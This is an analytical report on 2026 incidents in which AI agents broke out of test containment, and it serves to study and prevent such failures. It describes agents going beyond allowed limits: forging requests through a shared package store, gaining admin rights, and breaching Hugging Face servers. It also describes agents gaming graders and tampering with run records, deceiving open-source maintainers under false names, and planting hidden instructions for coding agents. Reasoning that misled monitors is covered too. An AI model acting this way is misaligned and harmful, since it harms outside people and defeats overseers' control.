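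Pillar sells software that monitors these handoffs between programs, so it has an interest in presenting them as a serious problem, but the makers' fixes support much of its case. Pillar recommends, among other things, asking for explicit approval when an agent creates or changes automation on the user's machine, and running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible.

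GitHub's cloud agent avoids part of this problem by working on a temporary computer, which GitHub destroys afterwards. The protection is weaker if a reviewer downloads the agent's branch, because an editor or another trusted program on the reviewer's own machine may act on the files before the reviewer has finished reading them.

### Delay and inattention

When GitHub made workflow approval optional, it acknowledged that waiting for a person "slows down the feedback loop" for finding out whether the agent's code passes the project's tests. The agent can run some tests on its own computer in the meantime, but the full set may need secrets or equipment that the agent lacks. If the agent finishes at night, the next round of corrections may have to wait until morning.

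Inattention is harder to measure. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, and take this as a sign that people readily grant more authority to get on with their work. But a high approval rate doesn't by itself show inattention, because if 99% of requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of them. A test of attention would need to include requests that users ought to refuse and count how many they approved.

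The growing volume of code that agents produce is a better reason to worry. In its November 2026 post on code review, GitHub wrote that human reviewers "can't read every line" of it. GitHub has begun to let models do some of the approving. With assisted permissions, which GitHub (2026) made generally available in October for Copilot on users' own machines, a language model judges each request to run a command, open a web address or use part of the file system. Requests it classes as clearly safe go ahead, and a person decides the rest. Users see fewer prompts, so they may read the remaining ones more carefully, but nobody checks a dangerous request that the model wrongly approves.

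An approval step provides security only if the agent cannot proceed without it. GitHub's workflow approval meets that condition by default, because jobs do not start until someone approves them. GitHub (2026) describes its approvals for changes to issues, however, as "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can apply a change directly instead of suggesting it.

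Teams can reserve human review for the changes that carry the most authority. For example, an administrator could let Copilot approve documentation changes but require a person to approve changes to workflows and build scripts. This would shorten the review queue, but somebody would have to update the list of sensitive files as the project adds hooks.

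## The shared package store at OpenAI, May to July 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI ran large numbers of agents in separate sandboxes, and many of them could write to the same internal service. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but they used the service to leave each other messages. By July they were sharing attack methods and leaked passwords there, and about 700 agents joined an intrusion at Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models.

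OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gives an outside view based on six days at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### Why the sandboxes had a package store

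Programmers build most software partly from packages, which are pieces of code that other people have published. A package store keeps copies of packages inside a company's network. When someone requests a package, the store supplies its copy or, if it has none, downloads one from a public registry and keeps it. OpenAI ran Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog, on its own systems.

The agents needed packages because many of their tasks involved writing and running programs. OpenAI connected their sandboxes to the store, and only the store fetched packages from outside. OpenAI would have lost much of its control over the agents' internet access if it had connected every sandbox to the public registries. It also expected the store to make its research systems more reliable.

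The compromise was sensible, but it left the agents able to reach one service that had internet access. Many sandboxes logged in to the store with the same credential. An agent could use that credential to write files as well as install packages, and other agents could read what it wrote. OpenAI did not explain why a credential for installing packages allowed this.

### Notes between agents in May

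On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on documents stored online. The agent's sandbox had no internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. After looking for other ways to get the documents, the agent tried server-side request forgery, an attack that makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. The attempt failed but left a file in the store.

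Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and left a note in the store asking for it. From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. OpenAI confirmed that the agents had built the message board with the shared credential, without exploiting a vulnerability.

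By 26 May, agents had found a request-forgery flaw they could exploit, partly by using information on the board. The store had internet access so that it could download packages, and the flaw let agents make it send requests to other addresses. This made the store a confused deputy, because agents with no internet connection could use the store's. At about this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

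### Administrator access, an alert and an outage

In June, OpenAI was also running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives the agent a vulnerability in a program, and the agent has to build a working attack that uses it to retrieve a flag. To measure everything the models could do, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a flaw in how the store renewed access tokens, which turned the ordinary shared credential into an administrator credential. One agent then created a permanent account for itself. Over the following days, agents installed plugins, which are scripts that add functions to the store, and these let them run commands on the store's server. This required no further flaw because administrators are allowed to install plugins, much as a PostgreSQL superuser is allowed to run programs.

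A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was "not required".

OpenAI did not publish their reasons. One likely explanation is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so a network scan can look normal even when its target is out of scope. OpenAI has since set out to define which kinds of agent behaviour require escalation and who may halt a test, which suggests neither was clear in June. It has also acknowledged that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents.

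One team had seen the board in late May, as had the responders of 27 June, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response in July did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant. OpenAI had programs to monitor its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had concentrated them on internal coding work and not on research runs like these.

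The agents' heavy use of the store made it crash late on 4 July. The next day, staff found the unauthorised account and the plugins, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They stopped giving new sandboxes the shared credential, blocked the flawed functions and reported the token flaw to JFrog. They also rebuilt the store, which erased the message board. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

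The response was quick and fairly thorough for a break-in, but the staff had treated the events as an attack on one server. The agents still had impossible tasks and a shared service, and the sandboxes still depended on the store to keep the agents off the internet.

### The July message board

The rebuilt store came online early on 6 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents were using it to reach the internet again.

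That evening, an agent started the main message board. The program it had to attack discarded the output of the faulty code, so the fault could not reveal the flag. After several hours, the agent worked out that its task was impossible. It had also noticed that other agents were fetching packages through the same store and that it could create folders there. It created a folder whose name was a request for help, and other agents found it and replied with folder names of their own.

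Removing the shared credential had not prevented this. Wijk and colleagues explain that agents could create these folders with the minimal permissions needed to install packages, and that the store was not designed to stop its users from communicating. A smaller board had appeared elsewhere in the store about five hours earlier, so blocking new folders alone would not have been enough.

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the participants were a small minority. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

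The agents divided the work and adopted conventions for pausing or vetoing each other's actions. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began assigning jobs. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it. Coordination was often poor. In one case, an agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

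### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but it got around them by exploiting the package store. On the same day, agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left accessible without a login, which gave them a more convenient base for working online. They did not breach Modal's own platform.

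The following day, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. These accounts could upload files, and on 11 July an agent used one to publish a dataset that exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face's servers read such files. A server returned some of its own credentials. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects and joined in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

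That afternoon, an agent exploited a different flaw to run commands on a Hugging Face server. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 servers in all and downloaded four private code repositories.

Agents also used a stolen key to change a private repository at Hugging Face and open a draft pull request, which automatically started the project's continuous-integration job. The job ran their code and sent a signal over the network. The pull request was closed without a merge, but the code had already run. GitHub's approval step is meant to reduce this risk.

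Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity involving the store's credentials. Later that day, agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to take control of a machine in OpenAI's systems and then of a whole research cluster. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of the credentials.

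### Which steps used features and which used flaws

| Features used as designed | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Writing notes to the store with the shared credential | Request forgery in the store, which gave agents internet access |
| Creating folders in the store and reading their names | A flaw in how the store renewed tokens, which gave agents administrator rights |
| Installing plugins in the store as an administrator | Unsafe processing of packages in the store, which let agents run code there and steal a signing key |
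| Uploading datasets to Hugging Face with a user's credentials | Flaws in how Hugging Face read datasets, which revealed secrets and let agents run commands |
| Opening a draft pull request that started an automatic job | A known flaw in Linux, which gave agents control of a machine at OpenAI |

Some of these features were available only because of an earlier flaw or leak. The plugin system worked as designed, but agents could use it only after the token flaw had made them administrators. The login system correctly accepted the exposed Hugging Face credentials. The mistake was that somebody had made them public, so they count as neither a software flaw nor an intended feature.

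JFrog made the same division in its response. It released fixes for the flaws in its store, but JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) presents the message board as a lesson that "even an upload credential left behind" can give agents a shared memory. JFrog has an interest in not counting the board as a defect in its product. Still, a store has to accept files to be of much use, and OpenAI had decided who could write to this one.

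The features let the agents coordinate. If one agent found a password or a way past a control, hundreds of others could use it within hours, and an agent whose run was ending could pass on its work. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone, but they say this is hard to establish without further experiments.

The July intrusion required more than intended features. The agents needed a flaw in the store to reach the internet, leaked credentials to upload datasets, and flaws at Hugging Face to get into its servers. But an episode in May came close to succeeding without any flaw. Agents in an unrelated training run had limited web access through a supervised service. They found six leaked Hugging Face credentials and used one to set up a small application there that relayed their requests to other sites. Hugging Face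 offers application hosting to its users, and OpenAI reported no vulnerability in this episode.

The security engineer Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, sees the July events as a familiar failure of isolation. The agents were supposed to be separate, he writes, but "there was a shared component with network access that every agent could reach". He is right about the design, since a single flaw in the store let agents get around the rule against internet access. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. The two positions are compatible, because poor isolation explains how the agents got out but not why so many of them were trying to.

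### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. A task that no model had solved was therefore far more likely to come up there than one of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Agents may also have spent longer on these tasks and so had more time to find the board, but a 47-fold difference is hard to dismiss.

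An unsolved task may still be possible. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets, or at least 269, cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. If that is right, models must have produced correct answers to some of these tasks, presumably by unintended routes. The estimate could be too high. Either way, the benchmark's scores did not measure only the skill OpenAI wanted to test.

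OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when given more reasoning effort, meaning more text in which to work through a problem. Some were given far more than OpenAI's customers can buy. Because OpenAI set these amounts, the comparison is better evidence that reasoning effort affected use of the board than it would be if the agents had chosen how long to work. It does not show whether longer runs made agents more willing to break rules or only gave them more chances.

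The agents rarely gave up. In its August post, OpenAI described the problem as "difficult tasks without a safe exit". This fits the results of *ImpossibleBench*, in which GPT-5 and o3 cheated much less when they could stop and ask for human help. Wijk and colleagues searched their records for agents that had thought of alerting a person to the hacking and found only three to six, none of which had tried. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no way to do it, including one that wrote "We can notify? No user" in its reasoning.

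### Rewards for probing the environment

The research model had already encountered broken tasks in training. In one, an agent had to publish a post on a social media site that ran inside its test environment, and the post's "updated" time had to read noon on 22 April 2025. The site's interface had no way to set the time. While exploring its environment, the agent found that its browser had root privileges. It used them to give itself full control and changed the time from outside the interface. The post then showed the required time, and the automatic grader rewarded the agent.

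This unintended route depended on ambient authority, because the browser had root privileges that it did not need to display a website. An agent with an ordinary browser would probably have failed the task. Reinforcement learning then made the problem worse, because when agents cannot complete a task as intended, only unintended routes earn rewards. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks but says it cannot easily catch them all in training runs of this size.

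Another agent had to recreate a piece of software by testing inputs and comparing the outputs with those of a hidden original. It found a vulnerability in the test setup, copied the original into its answer and received a reward. The browser's excess privileges were closer to a misconfiguration than a vulnerability, but this difference hardly mattered for the model's training because the reward was the same.

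OpenAI later used AI monitors to review the training records and found that probing of the environment had become more common during part of a training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this communication began because it had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and they extended the habit to other channels. The model was also in training while the first message board and the route to the internet were open, so it may have learned to look for them.

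These findings suggest but don't prove that rewards encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI did not report a comparison with a similar model trained without the faulty tasks, and a model may probe more during training because it is becoming more capable. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the training, because it was outside the agreed scope of their investigation.

### What the agents were looking for

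In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI said the models had become "hyperfocused" on obtaining the solution to the test, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August, the company still described looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, in the hope of fooling it. By their account, the agents already had the answers, because they had found a general way to work out the flags within hours of starting the board. But some had read in the paper on ExploitGym that a flag counts only if the agent obtained it through the intended vulnerability, and they expected the scorer to read the records of their runs and reject their answers.

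The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When asked for one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

These percentages are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did the classifying, and the investigators did not have time to check its work in detail. They noted that the two motives were hard to separate, since a record of an earlier attempt might reveal either a solution or something about the scorer. Some agents had also tampered with the records of their own runs, though the investigators found only small-scale cases.

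The accounts overlap, since OpenAI also reported that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flags because of what they believed about the scorer. The desire for solutions fits the agents' earlier searches for missing files and test material, while the investigators' explanation better explains why agents continued once they had the answers.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have submitted their answers and passed. If they had known this, many would probably have stopped before the intrusion, and OpenAI would have recorded a large number of false successes. The misunderstanding also shows a limit of keeping solutions off the internet, since an agent that already has the answer may still look for information about how its work will be graded.

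Neither motive fully explains the agents that acted against their own interests. Some deliberately risked failing their tasks in experiments that could help only other agents. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 25 had received a direct assignment and 21 aimed to help other agents. As with the PocketOS deletion, "specification gaming" does not describe these cases well.

Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions, which were to use only the intended vulnerability. One reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". At least one declined to join the attack for this reason. Others argued that the task was impossible and that their peers were already taking part. Unlike the o1 run, the intrusion is therefore evidence of agents knowingly going out of scope.

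### Changes to the sandboxes and monitoring

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and cut the research sandboxes off from the store. It also shut down the research model and locked its files. It later removed the store from the sandboxes.

In the new design, high-risk agents run inside virtual machines with two independent sets of network limits, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of computers. If an agent breaks out of its sandbox, the outer limits should still restrict it. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services the agents can still reach.

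OpenAI no longer allows high-risk agents to reach the internet, directly or through another service, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web pages for specific kinds of work. The ban on indirect paths matters most, because the old sandboxes had no direct connection either. To enforce it, OpenAI has to check what each shared service can reach as well as what the agent can reach. The stored-page service will need particular care because, like the package store, it is shared by agents and gets material from outside.

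OpenAI is also extending its monitoring to all work in which a model uses tools. AI monitors read the model's reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying event. If the people on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. This reverses the default in June, when the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it.

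OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors knowing what the agents had done, so this was an easier test than detecting a new kind of incident. The older system had also produced a useful alert two weeks before the breach, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the faster detection.

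### Changes to training and the hundredfold fall

OpenAI plans to add more examples of safe agent behavior to early training. During reinforcement learning, it will use additional graders to discourage unsafe actions and train agents to resist messages from unverified channels. It is also setting thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run. The measures in its technical report include training models to be more honest about failure, but none gives an agent a way to hand back a task it believes is impossible.

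After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often agents compromise infrastructure outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. OpenAI found that the rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran in a production setup, with the software and standing instructions that customers get, than when it ran with the short, general instructions used in research tests. The technical report names the ChatGPT setup in one place and the coding tool Codex in another, and calls the Codex experiments preliminary.

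A fall of this size suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on an agent's circumstances. OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the result does not show which change helped. "Could fall" may also describe the best result rather than a typical one. OpenAI did not give the original rate or the number of runs.

Even a hundredfold reduction may be too small when a company runs many agents at once. If 20,000 agents attempt a benchmark and 5% would normally compromise other systems, that reduction lowers the number that do so from 1,000 to 10. In July, one agent's request for help was enough to start a board that 1,200 agents eventually used.

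Codex can also use a second model to review actions that need higher permissions before they run. In preliminary tests on records of the incident, this second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But OpenAI had left its production safeguards out of the July tests to see what the models could do without them. OpenAI can add clearer limits to future tests, but if it blocks every dangerous action, it will learn less about the models' abilities.

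OpenAI's first major model after these changes was GPT-6 Astra, released in September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitors flagged it for serious misconduct about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, quotes a stronger result, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. It also cites outside tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software.

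OpenAI warns that Astra sometimes recognises when it is being tested, and that its written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. The monitors rely partly on that reasoning, so some of the drop in flags could be due to misconduct they missed.

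## Internet access in cyber tests at the UK AI Security Institute, July 2026

In July 2026 AISI gave its agents an internet connection so that they could download tools for a hacking exercise. Some of them used it to target people who had nothing to do with the exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, no agent escaped from its sandbox or tried to. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to exploit a flaw to get from their sandboxes to the open internet.

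### The test and its open connection

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with its existing one. An agent had to solve a challenge on the range, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, of which 43 used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from the institute's other systems.

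AISI wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with these models, so it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous hacking). It also let the models use the internet, because a human attacker would have access too.

To download a tool, an agent only has to read files from a few sites, but the open connection also let it register accounts, send email and publish code. AISI gave the agents this connection deliberately, so there was no misconfiguration to correct or flaw to patch. It had granted far more access than the task needed, although it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

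The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) was most surprised that the agents had no network restrictions. Since the classifiers were also off, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". AISI says that evaluators commonly used such settings. It says it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had some warning, because its own study of cheating, published the same month, had recorded models attacking computers other than their targets.

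### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet, in 10 runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traced most of the 19 actions to one agent's sustained activity, so the nine runs were not nine separate decisions to leave the exercise. Chance would produce a split this uneven between Mythos 5 and Sol only about 2% of the time, but that figure assumes independent runs.

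That agent, running on Mythos 5, searched GitHub for words related to the exercise and found a real open-source project, which it apparently took to be part of the test. It then proposed a change containing harmful code. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, the agent created a second account to endorse the change and emailed the project's maintainers under false names. It also left hidden instructions for any coding agent that might read the project's pages.

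A suspicious member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. When a GitHub user warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent then replaced the harmful code with a new version that was also harmful and claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake. The maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

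The agent did not need a vulnerability in GitHub, because anyone can open an account there and propose a change to a public project. The maintainer's right to refuse the change was the control that worked, and GitHub requires the same kind of approval step for its own agent.

AISI discovered the activity when its general security monitoring flagged Tor traffic on the morning of 28 July. The agent was using Tor, a network that disguises where a connection comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but by then the out-of-scope activity had lasted about three days. If the agent had used only ordinary connections, it might have continued for longer.

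### AISI's explanations

The technical report lists five possible factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In its public account, AISI gives most weight to the agent's persistence. The task was hard, and the agent kept looking for ways to complete it. Some of the ways it found involved deceiving people, which nobody had told it to do.

AISI had also made the task harder by mistake. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. These runs resemble the impossible tasks in OpenAI's tests, and AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards such behaviour. But some agents acted the same way in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompts cannot fully explain the behaviour.

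The lack of monitoring built for the test explains why the activity lasted so long, but the models' training is a more promising explanation for why it began. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) compares a model's behavior before and after training that gave it chances to cheat, a kind of comparison missing from OpenAI's account of its own incident. Anthropic trained the model on 80 of its real training environments in which models had cheated, or could have. In simulations based partly on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents, the model went further after this training than before, breaking out of its sandbox and attacking outside systems.

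The experiment shows that rewards for cheating can produce this sort of conduct, but it used them to an extreme degree. Anthropic reviewed its production training environments in spring 2026 and flagged just over 10% of them for various faults. It has not established that such faults caused what Mythos 5 did.

### Limits that nobody stated

AISI did not tell the agents to use the internet only for downloads or to avoid social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access. In the technical report, AISI acknowledges that it had not "explicitly told" the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training, which is supposed to make them act as their developers intend, needed such instructions.

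The agent's behaviour is partly defensible because its job was to attack, it had an open connection, and no instruction ruled out the route it took. By the tests used for the earlier cases, it went out of scope without disobeying anyone.

The defence is weaker here than it was for the Claude Code agent that deleted shared branches. That agent's user had permission to delete them, and the only doubt was about what the user wanted. AISI had no authority over the open-source project, so it could not have permitted the attack, either explicitly or by staying silent. The attack was unauthorized in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense because it went against the wishes of the maintainer, who controlled the project. GitHub also confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its written terms of service.

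An agent can exceed a limit that its operator never stated, if it could reasonably have worked out that the limit existed. Few people would need to be told not to trick a stranger into running harmful code. But if the stranger is a character in the exercise, tricking them may be part of the task. Whether the agent exceeded a limit therefore depends largely on whether it thought the maintainer was a real person or a character.

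### Did the agent know its targets were real?

In August, AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world, and called the evidence mixed. According to iTnews, the agent reasoned at one point that GitHub was probably "genuinely real". The agent still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated this for AISI in a series of experiments, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). When a long run exceeds the amount of text a model can handle at once, software condenses the earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code, edited it and let the model continue. A simulator supplied all the responses, so nothing reached the real internet.

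The researchers added as many as 16 clarifications saying or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers stopped the run and asked the model directly about the attack, it usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. It took about four clarifications for the model to give that answer more than half the time.

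The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which the researchers found concerning. However, it had attacked in all 25 when given only facts about the victim. The drop suggests that a plain prohibition would have prevented much of what happened in July, even though the model apparently had the information to work out the limit for itself.

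Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It often cited a file in the project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Some of its arguments were circular. For example, it reasoned that a properly designed exercise would not depend on attacking a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the design. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the model continue.

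They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect and that they rely heavily on the model's own words. The experiments also began when Mythos 5 was already well into its attack, and might have gone differently if they had started at the beginning.

### Eight models in simulated scenarios

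To test whether other models would do the same, the researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each named an in-scope target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model then tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver harmful code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
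| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The low figures may understate how often these models would attack under other conditions. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as difficulty opening an account, so it might attack more often where the obstacles were smaller. The newer Claude models mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. But they also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was due to that suspicion.

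GPT-6 Astra's figure is uncertain because its reasoning correctly identified the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of its runs. It may behave differently when it doesn't identify the results as fabricated. Opus 4.8 reached the text limit in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate could have been higher with a higher limit.

### Open connections at an outside evaluator

A few days before AISI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real organisations during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, all in environments supplied by the evaluation company Irregular (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

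Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. But the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Unlike AISI's, this connection was a misconfiguration in the strict sense, because neither company had meant to provide it.

The agents then exploited weak passwords and services that required no login, which are misconfigurations on the victims' side. In one case they exploited a SQL injection flaw, which is a vulnerability. Another agent used an ordinary feature of a public registry to publish a software package.

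Three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In all four runs it recognised the real company as real, and in none did it stop for that reason. It got into a database and obtained several hundred rows of live data.
- Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, in the hope that the exercise's fictional company would install it. It noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was not. Fifteen real systems ran the package before PyPI removed it, about an hour after publication.
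- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it realised that the company had no connection with the exercise, it ended the attack.

In July, Anthropic considered these events closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed. It also thought the pattern was consistent with newer models behaving better. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they wrote. When Anthropic reran the research model from points in its record, the model usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

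The evidence against Mythos 5 was stronger. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the PyPI run separately, and they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. Its earlier commitment to the plan had misled it more than its surroundings had. The false statement about internet access may have contributed, but Mythos 5 made similar claims about simulated people at AISI, where the access was deliberate.

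Anthropic also measured how long a stated limit remains effective. It inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of cases when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. A prohibition at the start of a run might work better, since it would come before the model had settled on a plan, but few operators would want to rely on it for a run that can last more than 30 hours.

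In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of test runs that its first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. This incident is a further hint that agents need a way to hand back a task, though Anthropic has not studied it as closely as the others. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious as these four.

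Other companies had similar trouble. Meta reported in August that one of its models had reached the internet during a test and hacked another organisation, and it blamed a mistake by its evaluation partner (Moon, 2026, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*). OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked a live website during an Irregular test because the fictional target had the same name. The software company Hexnode, summarising OpenAI's statement, says the model exploited a basic vulnerability and used credentials associated with the site. Shared names have come up more than once, which suggests the simple precaution of checking that nobody owns a fictional company's web address before using that company in a test.

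### Changes to the tests and outside review

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had made the promised changes and could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. When they grant it, finer network controls are meant to restrict what an agent can reach while preserving some realism. New real-time monitoring of each run can flag or block out-of-scope actions.

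AISI also promised more checks that tasks are correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. Later in the year, the hardest range it used for GPT-6.2 Astra still gave the agents more initial access than AISI had intended, though that error was inside the simulated network.

Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow similar rules. They should block internet access by default, verify this before every evaluation and confirm that each challenge is solvable. Every prompt should state what is out of scope, phrased as an instruction. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would be false in that case, and may encourage the model to treat whatever it finds as simulated.

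AISI's August list of changes put less emphasis on wording and more on limits that an agent cannot ignore. AISI (2026) wrote in October that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". The results with Mythos 5 support using both prohibitions and enforced limits. A prohibition takes almost no effort to add and stopped most attacks, but not all.

Live monitors can be misled if they rely on a model's reasoning. Anthropic found that monitors that review records after a run would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its new blocking monitors, which act during a run, reliably caught such behaviour in tests. A monitor with a list of in-scope addresses can also flag a connection to PyPI without evaluating the model's reasoning.

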